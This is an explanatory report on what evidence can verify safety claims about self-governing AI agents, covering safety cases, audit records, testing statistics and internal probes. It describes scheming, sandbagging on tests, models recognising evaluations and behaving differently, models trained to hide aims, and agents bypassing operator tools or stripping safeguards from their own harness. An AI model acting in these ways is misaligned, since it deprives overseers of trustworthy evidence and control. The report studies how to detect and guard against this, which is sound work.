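# Evidence needed to verify safety claims for self-governing autonomous AI systems

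## What it means to verify a safety claim about a self-governing AI system

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as code, email or databases. Some agents work for long periods without anyone approving each step, apply rules to their own conduct and rewrite parts of their own software. As a hypothetical example, a developer or the agent itself might say, "This agent governs itself, can undo its actions, logs everything, and changes itself only within fixed bounds." This statement contains four claims, about governance, reversibility, auditability and self-modification, and each needs its own evidence.

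Outsiders can see little evidence of this kind. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers what developers had made public about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. It lists no public information for 135 of its 240 safety entries, which number eight per agent. It documents third-party testing for three agents and lists no information on such testing for 23. Developers may have run tests they never published, so these numbers measure what outsiders can learn, not how safe the agents are.

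### What an agent is and which parts of it can change

Definitions of "agent" vary between fields. Staufer and colleagues counted a system as an agent only if it met four criteria: it makes consequential decisions without continuous user input; it breaks a high-level goal into steps, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own; it can change things on a computer as well as read them; and it can handle vague instructions and new tasks. Agents differ widely in how much they involve people. Some wait for the user after each set of actions, while some business agents start work when an email arrives and run without human involvement.

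Every agent of this type combines a model with a harness. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and permissions. In Anthropic's coding agent, for example, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model (*What makes a harness a harness*, 2026). *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on a set of 50 programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another. With only 50 tasks, the exact ratio means little, but the harness can make a large difference, so a test result applies to the model and harness together and can become outdated when the harness changes.

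All of these parts can change while the agent is in use. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts them into the model, the context (instructions and long-term memory), the tools, and the architecture that connects them. Below, self-modification means any change a system makes to its own weights, memory, tools, instructions or harness. Shah (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describes harnesses that do this in a loop, in which the system diagnoses failures from records of its own runs, proposes patches to its code, validates them and deploys the update.

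A change that looks minor can still matter for safety. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (March 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a small helper function to send email directly, bypassing the email tool its operator controls in a way nobody planned for at design time. The paper calls this an emerging concern, since most agents deployed in companies at the time could not run arbitrary code.

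### What "self-governing" means in practice

A self-governing system is an agent that sets, interprets or enforces some of the rules on its own conduct, or decides on changes to itself. Designs differ in which of these jobs they give the agent. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the agent consults a set of rules before every consequential action and decides for itself whether to proceed, correct itself or pass the matter to a person. This agent interprets the rules but does not make them.

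Other designs let agents make their own rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a simulated fishery in which five agents propose rules as short computer programs, vote on them, and are bound by the ones that pass. Self-government raised the survival of the intact group by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when scarcity was fatal. *AgentCity* (2026) describes a simulated economy in which agents write only the operational rules, while people write the foundational rules, which the agents cannot change.

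An AI system can have rules that nothing enforces. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) discusses Emergence World, a simulated town whose agents vote and make their own laws. In its first season, nothing enforced those laws. A town running on the model Grok lost all ten agents within four days, while a town running on Gemini kept all ten, so the lack of enforcement alone cannot explain the outcomes. "Self-governing" would have been a fair description of both towns, but the term doesn't specify who wrote the rules, what happens when an agent breaks one, or whether the agent can switch them off.

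### The four properties

Governance covers the rules on an agent's conduct and how those rules are made, enforced and changed. It includes limits that people set before the agent runs. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations to design these limits at the planning stage, for instance by restricting the agent's access to tools and outside systems. A claim that an agent is well governed therefore has to cover whether the rules exist and are enforced.

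Reversibility is a property of single actions. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for it: a full record of the earlier state, existing permission to write that state back without another person's help, and no outside party who has seen, received or acted on the change. A refund meets a looser standard, compensation, because it offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a description of "undo" should cover consequences as well as commands. For example, reverting a local file does not retract a release.

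Auditability is a system's capacity to produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for someone to judge its conduct later. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from auditing, which is reconstructing what happened, and from accountability, which is the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. They say an auditor must be able to answer five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. An auditor may be unable to answer the first question even if the log has an entry for every action. If an entry records a database query but omits the query's contents, nobody can reconstruct what the agent did.

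Self-modification is bounded when the agent can change only certain parts of itself, and each change must pass a change gate, a test outside the agent's control, before it takes effect. In *Self-Harness* (2026), for example, a model proposes small edits to its own harness, and the edits go through regression tests (checks that earlier abilities still work). The loop logs rejected edits without applying them, and the weights and the evaluator stay fixed. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) points out that an agent that edits its harness may remove safety restrictions written into it, so the project kept all its safeguards in parts that the agent could not modify.

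### From self-description to assurance

A company's annual accounts are its own description of its finances. Invoices, contracts and bank statements are evidence. An auditor who asks the bank for the company's balance and compares it with the figure in the accounts is verifying one claim. The auditor's opinion, which names the period and the standards applied, gives shareholders some assurance about the accounts as a whole.

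The same four terms apply to agents. A self-description is any statement about a system's safety that the system or its developer makes before anyone else has checked it, and it may well be true. Evidence is anything that helps show whether it is true, such as test results, logs or the model's weights. Verification means checking a specific claim against evidence that the party making the claim does not control. The bank's letter is worth more to the auditor than the company's ledger because the company did not write the letter. Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, stated with its scope, its assumptions and the errors it cannot rule out.

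Assurance comes in degrees. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that reviewers and auditors in other industries offer either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, with the second implying more confidence. They also warn of an expectations gap familiar from finance, where the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud but auditors work under a narrower mandate. Describing an agent as "audited" on its product page would invite the same mistake. To interpret that label, a reader needs to know which claims the auditor checked and how much the auditor took on the developer's word.

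### When a claim is auditable

Some claims cannot reach verification at all, because nothing would count as checking them. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable when it specifies four things before any verdict:

- the policy, and which version of it
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that the check requires, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers
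- the decision rule.

The list is adapted from ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard. Under that standard, a practitioner first asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained.

The claim "Our agent is safe" meets none of the four requirements. It doesn't specify a policy that defines unsafe behavior, the period and actions it covers, the records to be used and who writes them, or a rule for deciding from those records whether the claim is true. Two careful auditors could therefore study the same agent and disagree without either making an error. More logging would not help, because the claim itself is incomplete.

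The claim that an agent "logs everything" is also hard to verify as worded, but a developer could make it specific enough to check. Suppose an agent pays suppliers from a bank account that only it can use. The developer could claim that every payment the agent made in March has an entry in its log with the correct amount and payee, as version 2 of the company's logging policy requires. An auditor would then match the complete March log, which the agent writes, line by line against the March statement, which the bank writes.

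Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope meets a stated policy. The claim is contradicted when the records establish that an authenticated action in scope violated the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, the record that should contain it must also be complete. The claim is supported when the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action conforms to the policy. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the audit identifies the missing record.

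In the payments example, one transfer on the bank statement with no entry in the log contradicts the claim. A full match supports it, provided that the agent had no other way to pay. If the bank can supply only three weeks of statements and those three weeks match, the claim is undecidable because nobody can tell whether the log is complete for the fourth week. That week should not count as a violation, since missing records don't show that the agent failed, or as compliance, since that would reward missing records.

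The verdicts concern a stated policy. They do not establish whether anyone broke the law or what a person who approved an action understood. Zhao and colleagues have not tested how reliably auditors reach the right verdict with the method. They illustrate it with constructed records about a firm's outgoing email, and they derive the three conditions on records by proof within an explicit model.

### Claims of presence and claims of absence

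A single unlogged payment disproves the claim that every payment has an entry, but supporting that claim requires a complete set of records, because it is equivalent to the claim that no payment lacks an entry. Each part of the sample self-description likewise contains both a claim that something is present and a claim that something is absent.

| Part of the self-description | What must be present | What must be absent |
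|---|---|---|
| "governs itself" | rules and a means of enforcing them | breaches that went unnoticed |
| "can undo its actions" | a working way to restore earlier states | actions that nobody can reverse |
| "logs everything" | a log | actions missing from the log |
| "changes itself only within fixed bounds" | a change gate | changes that bypassed the gate |

A single demonstration can show that an agent is able to do something, such as restore a deleted file or write working attack code. To show that an agent cannot do something, or did not do it, an auditor must rule out every case that nobody observed, and different histories can leave identical evidence. For example, an agent that made three payments and logged all three has the same log as an agent that made four and left one out. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which builds on the work of Zhao and colleagues, states that a record that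 only the audited party writes cannot establish that nothing is missing from it.

Tests of a model's aims face the same difficulty. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that a model that hides an aim during evaluation produces the same test record as one that never had it. Running more tests does not distinguish the two if the first model hides its aim successfully every time. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient to show that a capability is present or to set bounds on bias, but not as proof that a model has no hidden objective. They call a safety claim "fragile" when its evidence does not support the inference to it or when an independent party cannot reproduce the check, though such a claim can still be true.

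It is easier to verify that an agent has no unlogged actions than that it has no hidden aims. A bank records a payment whether or not the agent does, so outside records can expose gaps in the agent's log, at least for actions that have to pass through a system that keeps such records. A hidden aim may have no outward effect until the model acts on it, and no outside system records a model's aims.

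### Five views of sufficient evidence

Researchers disagree about what kind of evidence would be enough. Some think thorough testing suffices if a safety case ties the results together. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, describe a safety case as a precise claim, evidence and an argument linking the two. Seth and Sankarapu argue that claims about hidden aims also need evidence from inside the model, from its weights and activations (the values it computes as it runs). Others want mathematical proof that a system, under stated assumptions about itself and its surroundings, cannot violate a stated property. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, would let a high-risk action go ahead only after separate outside sources have each confirmed one of its preconditions, and would leave the agent's reasoning alone. Brundage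 and colleagues want independent auditors with deep access to non-public information to examine the developer's whole organisation, including how it makes decisions about safety.

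## The view that testing and a structured safety argument are enough

Regulators license nuclear power stations, petrochemical plants and railways without proof that nothing will go wrong. The operator submits a safety case, which the regulator must approve before granting the licence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that developers of the most capable AI systems could work in a similar way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* adopts a Ministry of Defence definition, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" argument that a system is safe for a stated use and setting.

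Older safety practice relied on design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not make developers think through how a whole system could fail. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer must argue otherwise. The argument has to concern outcomes, so a list of the tests the developer ran is not enough. Some risk can remain, as long as the case states how much. For example, Buhl and colleagues sketch an objective of keeping the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million.

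Supporters think safety cases suit AI especially well because nobody knows which fixed rules would make an AI system safe, and developers know more about their systems than regulators do. It therefore makes sense to let developers choose their methods and then require them to defend the choice. Writing out the argument also exposes its gaps. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy an advanced system if nobody can write an adequate safety case for it. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

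### A small safety case for a coding agent

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument, and the argument is the easiest part to leave out. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose testers plant 500 faulty changes in a company's code and the reviewers catch 490. The company can apply this result to an agent's faults only if it can argue that they would resemble the planted ones. A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument, such as "the agent hides its faults better than the testers did", and a good safety case lists its defeaters.

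*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write product code. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

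The case then assigns half of this allowance, 1 in 20,000, to harm that involves human malice. It splits the other half equally between mistakes and scheming (covertly pursuing an aim the company does not share), at 1 in 40,000 each. Writing the numbers down makes errors easier to find. For example, scheming could do harm through the product code or through RobotCorp's own computer systems, but the draft allots the whole 1 in 40,000 to the product code, leaving nothing for the computer systems. The case also gives no support for the overall allowance, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge.

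The part of the case that covers code review can be cut down to five claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A gate blocks any change that does not match an approved request | Share of unmatched test changes that the gate blocks | The approved request is itself wrong or incomplete |
| Several automated checkers, which the agent cannot alter, catch harmful changes | Repeated attacks by testers who learn what the checkers rejected | The checkers all miss the same faults |
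| A check across many changes finds harm that no single change reveals | Planted attacks spread over two to five changes | There is no earlier practice to set targets by |
| Two people review safety-relevant changes without first seeing the agent's explanation | A trial comparing reviewers who see the explanation with reviewers who do not | A well-hidden fault gets past both |
| The company can suspend the agent and withdraw its changes | A drill with a real alarm | The harm happens before anyone responds |

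Together, these claims are meant to be sufficient to establish the top one, provided that no single weakness defeats several of them at once. Barrett and colleagues list that condition as an open defeater of high severity. They also mark the evidence for these claims as still "to be gathered", so the case supports a decision about whether to pay for building and testing the controls, which is smaller than the decision RobotCorp started with. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute likewise say that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system.

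### Types of argument and the evidence they need

An inability argument is that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried. The argument needs capability tests in which testers get the best performance they can out of the system. It also needs reasons for the chosen danger threshold, such as expert judgement or studies of how much the system helps people do harmful things. Because users find better ways to prompt and equip a model after its release, a sketch by Buhl and colleagues adds a margin for a year of such improvements.

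Inability arguments weaken as models improve, and they can depend on unstated safeguards. Google DeepMind published one about scheming, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months checking its logic and building counter-cases. Barrett and colleagues later observed that the case assumed Google's own internal oversight, which a customer who buys the model does not get. They plan to drop the inability argument from the RobotCorp case and expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable systems.

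A control argument claims that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the system tried to cause it. The evidence comes from a red team, a group that tries to break the safeguards. The team's failure is weak evidence unless its members were skilled and had good reason to try hard, so the AI Security Institute wants the safety case to include a positive argument that the team's search for weaknesses was reliable. An agent with permission to edit production code already has the means to do damage, so its safety case will probably rely mainly on a control argument.

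A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but reliably does not. Behavioural tests are weakest here because a system could hide its aims during testing, so Buhl and colleagues expect these arguments to need evidence from a model's internals or its training. A related type, deference, relies on other AI systems' judgment that the first one is safe, so the question becomes whether those systems can be trusted. As of August 2026, Barrett and colleagues knew of no safety case based on a model's good aims that a customer such as RobotCorp could reuse.

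### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent fails each task with the same unknown probability p, and that each task is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

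After 300 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tasks without a failure. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test record alone cannot establish that. A single failure in n tasks raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

At 1,000 tasks a day, three million tasks take more than eight years. Running many copies of the agent at once shortens the wait, but someone still has to check whether each result was correct. For a long coding task, that can take more effort than running the test.

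The rule also explains why engineers prefer several layers of protection. Assume that RobotCorp's agent will attempt sabotage once, and that code review alone must keep the chance of a miss below 1 in 40,000. To support that figure, reviewers would have to catch all of 120,000 planted changes. Suppose instead that physical limits on the robot stop 99 in 100 of the harmful changes that get past review. Review may then miss 1 in 400, and the company could support the two figures, each at 95% confidence, with 1,200 clean trials of review and 300 of the physical limits. That reduces the total from 120,000 trials to 1,500, but the saving disappears if the changes that fool the reviewers are also the ones that the physical limits fail to stop.

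Safety engineers ran into these limits long before modern AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

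Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. In one program Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities, because no feasible experiment can show that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

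Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, similarly found that the reliability required of the most critical software is often higher than anyone can demonstrate. The international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges the same difficulty, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing cannot bring the bound low enough for aircraft but questions whether the software needs to be that reliable.

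These results show that testing alone cannot prove that a risk is very small. They do not refute the view that testing and a safety case are enough together, because a safety case can add other evidence, such as how engineers designed the system and what limits the damage it can do. However, the smaller the claimed probability, the more the case depends on its argument rather than its tests. That is a reason for caution because, as Strigini (2025) notes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong.

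### Tests unlike real use and correlated failures

The 3/n rule assumes that testers draw tasks at random from the work the agent will actually do. If the tests leave out a kind of task that makes up 1 in 1,000 real tasks, the agent could fail every task of that kind and have an overall failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000, no matter how many tests it passes. Such gaps are hard to avoid with AI agents. Among the defeaters Barrett and colleagues list for the DeepMind case are that its stealth tests were deliberately less realistic than real deployment, and that tools, memory and accumulated context might give a model abilities it lacked during testing. Lee and colleagues add that an outside supplier may update the underlying model without the agent's owner having any control over the update.

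The test tasks may also not be independent. If testers generate three million tasks from 1,000 templates, and the agent passes or fails each template as a whole, they have effectively run 1,000 trials, and the bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000. Copies of an agent also share the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail can make thousands fail on the same day, a risk that a per-task failure rate does not measure.

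### Models that recognise tests

A model may also work out that it is being tested and behave better than usual. If so, a run without failures bounds its failure rate in tests but not in real use.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts from a set of 746 came from tests or real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of three commercial families did best. On a subset of benchmarks that were easy to recognize as tests, three leading models labelled the transcripts as tests in more than 83% of their answers on average. Asking the question prompts a model to look for signs of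 a test, so Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly.

Rates are much lower when researchers count only cases where a model itself raises the possibility that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9% of transcripts for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. It also describes how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including robot control. Their visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes where the model controlled a robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate in its test environments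 but calls it a lower bound, since a model can notice a test without writing that down.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes behaviour. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous task could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where refusing might be the correct answer, and then carried out the pour its operator had ordered.

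Experiments that directly alter a model's reasoning have also produced conflicting results. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found that inserting or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. An outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports.

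The effect on the statistics could be large. Suppose a model recognises nine in ten tests as tests and behaves as it would in real use only in the tenth. Then only 300,000 of three million clean tests count, and the bound rises from one in a million to ten in a million. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish how recognisable each benchmark is alongside its results, so that safety cases can account for it.

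The damage from test recognition also depends on the type of argument. Barrett and colleagues rate it as a severe problem for the inability part of the RobotCorp case and as irrelevant to the control parts. When testers plant faulty code to see whether reviewers catch it, they are testing the reviewers, so the agent's beliefs don't affect the result. The exception would be a red team that uses the agent to write the attacks, since the agent could write weak ones on purpose.

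### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, support safety cases but challenge the comparison with aviation and nuclear power. They argue that AI researchers cite the success of safety cases in other industries while leaving out much of what those industries do. The track record of the established methods is no reason to trust AI safety cases that don't use them.

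Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize the timing of AI safety cases. In established practice, developers work on a safety case from the start of design until the system is retired, whereas most AI safety cases address the decision to deploy a finished model. In effect, the developer argues that the system is safe because nobody found a problem with it. Aircraft makers test engines against bird strikes, but confidence in an engine also rests on design decisions made years earlier. Feakins and colleagues also want developers to identify hazards systematically, reduce each one, and record who accepts the remaining risk. Otherwise, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

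Their worked case study starts from the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophe. It examines two hazardous events. In the first, the system has capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the second, it is deceptively aligned, meaning it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each.

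A simpler example in the same paper shows how a developer handles the weapons risk. Training data contains dangerous information that the developer cannot remove completely. Training on human feedback makes the model less likely to share it, but some harmful requests still succeed. The developer therefore adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including the risk that training on human feedback can make the model more likely to flatter its users.

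The case study shows how to organise evidence over a system's whole life, but its evidence comes from published research by various groups, so it does not establish that any particular system is safe. Problems in that research also affect the case study. For example, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. *The Evaluation Differential* points out that this training also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may come from models having learned to recognise the test.

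### Revising a case as evidence arrives

Supporters of AI safety cases can answer that the method does not require a case to stop at deployment. Buhl and colleagues already described a safety case as a "living document" in 2024. If a case assumes that a model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should measure the actual share after release and update the case if the two differ or someone finds a new way around the safeguards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that passage but consider it brief, and find that AI safety cases written since then contain little about the rest of a system's life.

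The RobotCorp draft first relied on the assumption, also made in the DeepMind case, that oversight designed for people would work equally well on AI agents. Nobody could support that assumption, partly because agents work faster than people and produce far more code, so Barrett and colleagues replaced it with the stricter review controls.

Revising a safety case helps only if a warning comes before serious harm. Monitoring detects a drop in refusals but may miss a concealed aim. Agents that modify themselves may also change faster than developers can retest them. RobotCorp's case covers one combination of model version, harness and permissions, and after any change the agent may propose code but not merge it until the company has repeated its tests. An agent that rewrote its harness every day would rarely be allowed to merge anything.

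## The view that evidence must come from inside the model

RobotCorp's review controls should work whatever aims its coding agent has. Some laws and standards also cover the model itself, including whether it has hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural testing cannot show this, because a model that hides an objective throughout the tests produces the same results as a model without one. They see this as a growing problem for regulation, since rules adopted between 2019 and early 2026 increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping human control, and has only a limited capacity to cause catastrophe. They want evidence from inside the model for such claims, but think the methods for getting it are not yet good enough to settle the claims alone.

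The argument depends heavily on how well the model hides its aim. Suppose a tester starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden aim, and let q be the chance that a single test exposes the aim if it exists. If the tests are independent and an innocent model always passes, the suspicion after n clean tests is

0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ / [0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ + 0.9].

If q is 1%, 300 clean tests reduce the probability of a hidden aim from 10% to about 0.5%. If q is zero, the probability stays at 10% however many tests the model passes. Nobody knows q for a real model with a real hidden aim, and researchers can estimate it only by planting aims in models and seeing how often auditors find them.

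### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

Suppose a developer reports that 2,000 private red-team conversations revealed no hidden aim. Seth and Sankarapu would call this fragile assurance on both of their grounds, because outsiders cannot repeat the conversations and, even if they could, the results would not show that the model has no hidden aim.

The audit gap is the difference between the access to a model that a rule relies on and the access that independent checkers have. Seth and Sankarapu measure both on a five-level scale that starts with questioning the model from outside. They colour a rule green if checkers already have the access it relies on, amber if a special access arrangement could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that no checker currently has at scale.

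Their inventory has 21 rows. Seventeen are governance instruments from 13 jurisdictions, and four are comparisons, such as a vetoed California bill. For each row, they noted what developers are asked to produce, what would have to be true inside the model for that to mean anything, what evidence is accepted, and what access that evidence assumes. They then compared the assumed access with what four evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI.

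Sixteen rows are amber and three are red, although the text of the paper gives the number of red rows as four. Singapore's testing framework is part green, because outside tests can check most of its claims, such as limits on bias. One row, a United Nations resolution, has no colour.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding is partly a matter of judgement. They checked only four rows against the primary legal texts and used secondary sources for the rest. When they recoloured the five most debatable amber rows as a test, at least 17 rows still had a gap for some type of claim.

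California's SB 53 accepts developers' own reports as evidence, which assumes no access to a model's internals. Its row is red because Seth and Sankarapu think the claims in those reports need deeper evidence. The colours therefore partly reflect their judgement about what evidence the claims need, as well as what the rules assume. Lawmakers may have meant to require only a documented process, in which case part of the gap is deliberate. Seth and Sankarapu accept this but reply that some legal texts contain claims that a documented process cannot establish.

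### Three kinds of internal evidence

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and its activations at each layer form a list of numbers, h. A linear probe turns that list into a single score, s = w · h + b, where w gives each number a weight and b is a constant. To build a probe for dishonesty, researchers collect honest and dishonest examples and choose the weights so that the dishonest ones score higher, without changing the model. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for instance, describes linear probes at six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through a model.

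A high score means the activations contain information correlated with dishonesty, but the model may not be using that information. Similarly, a thermometer on a wall can track whether the heating is on without controlling it.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. Suppose a model refuses a request for help with a weapon and answers a harmless question about cooking. Researchers run the weapon request again but replace the activations at one site with those from the cooking question. If the model now complies, the refusal depended on something at that site. Researchers can also switch a component off and see whether the model refuses less often.

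The third method compares the model before and after safety training. If a probe finds a pattern linked to refusal only in the later version, the pattern probably came from the training. The developer has less reason to credit the training if the earlier version already had the pattern.

### A pilot with fixed thresholds

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer claims that its model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer supplies ordinary refusal rates and all three kinds of internal evidence. Before the check begins, an independent body sets minimum standards:

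| Evidence | Minimum standard |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | AUROC of at least 0.95 on concealment scenarios that the probe was not trained on |
| Activation patching | Switching off the identified components changes refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations |
| Before and after training | The pattern is stronger after safety training |

An outside verifier then repeats the analysis inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the weights and training data sealed. The computing budget is fixed in advance, for example at one day on a single H100 chip, so that the verifier cannot keep searching until it finds something. The verifier publishes the result even if the check fails.

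Probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible today on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but full patching is not feasible on models above 405 billion parameters because running them in current enclaves adds prohibitive overhead. Comparing a model before and after safety training also requires the earlier version, which developers may not want to share for competitive reasons.

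The pilot's example, that a model refuses weapons requests, is a weaker claim than the one that motivates the argument, that a model has no hidden aim. Testers can already measure refusals by observing the model's behaviour. A hidden aim is harder to probe for, because building the probe requires labelled examples of the aim and an auditor may not know what to look for. If the pilot succeeds, it will show that outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, but not whether such evidence can rule out an unknown aim.

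### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a secret in a model and another team tries to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used such a game to study sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of them trained to do badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits as distractions. The auditors, also three or four people, had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models.

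The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. One sandbagger, Cedar, had 70 billion parameters, but the red team had trained it to imitate a real model with 8 billion, so its mistakes looked natural. The auditors concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three benign models, though the scoring rules probably encouraged exaggerated confidence.

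The internal evidence against Cedar was correct. Deception probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but the auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. They had some reason for doubt, because the red team had taught two models to overuse double negatives, and that habit alone triggered the probes. Probes also failed on the second sandbagger, although the auditors' own checks gave them reason to ignore those readings.

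In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct solution sharply raised its performance, which exposed it. The auditors still scored only two out of five, partly because they ran out of time and partly because the same training improved some benign models.

Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Later analysis showed that one correct example per task would have brought out the full performance of both sandbaggers. This helps a developer making an inability argument, who needs to know the model's full ability but not its motives. However, the red team had built the underperformance in directly, and sandbagging that arises on its own may be harder to remove.

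One game with five models cannot give a reliable detection rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, so that the exercise could be repeated many times. The researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right.

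The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the audited model. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued. Internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on the models with the strongest training against confession.

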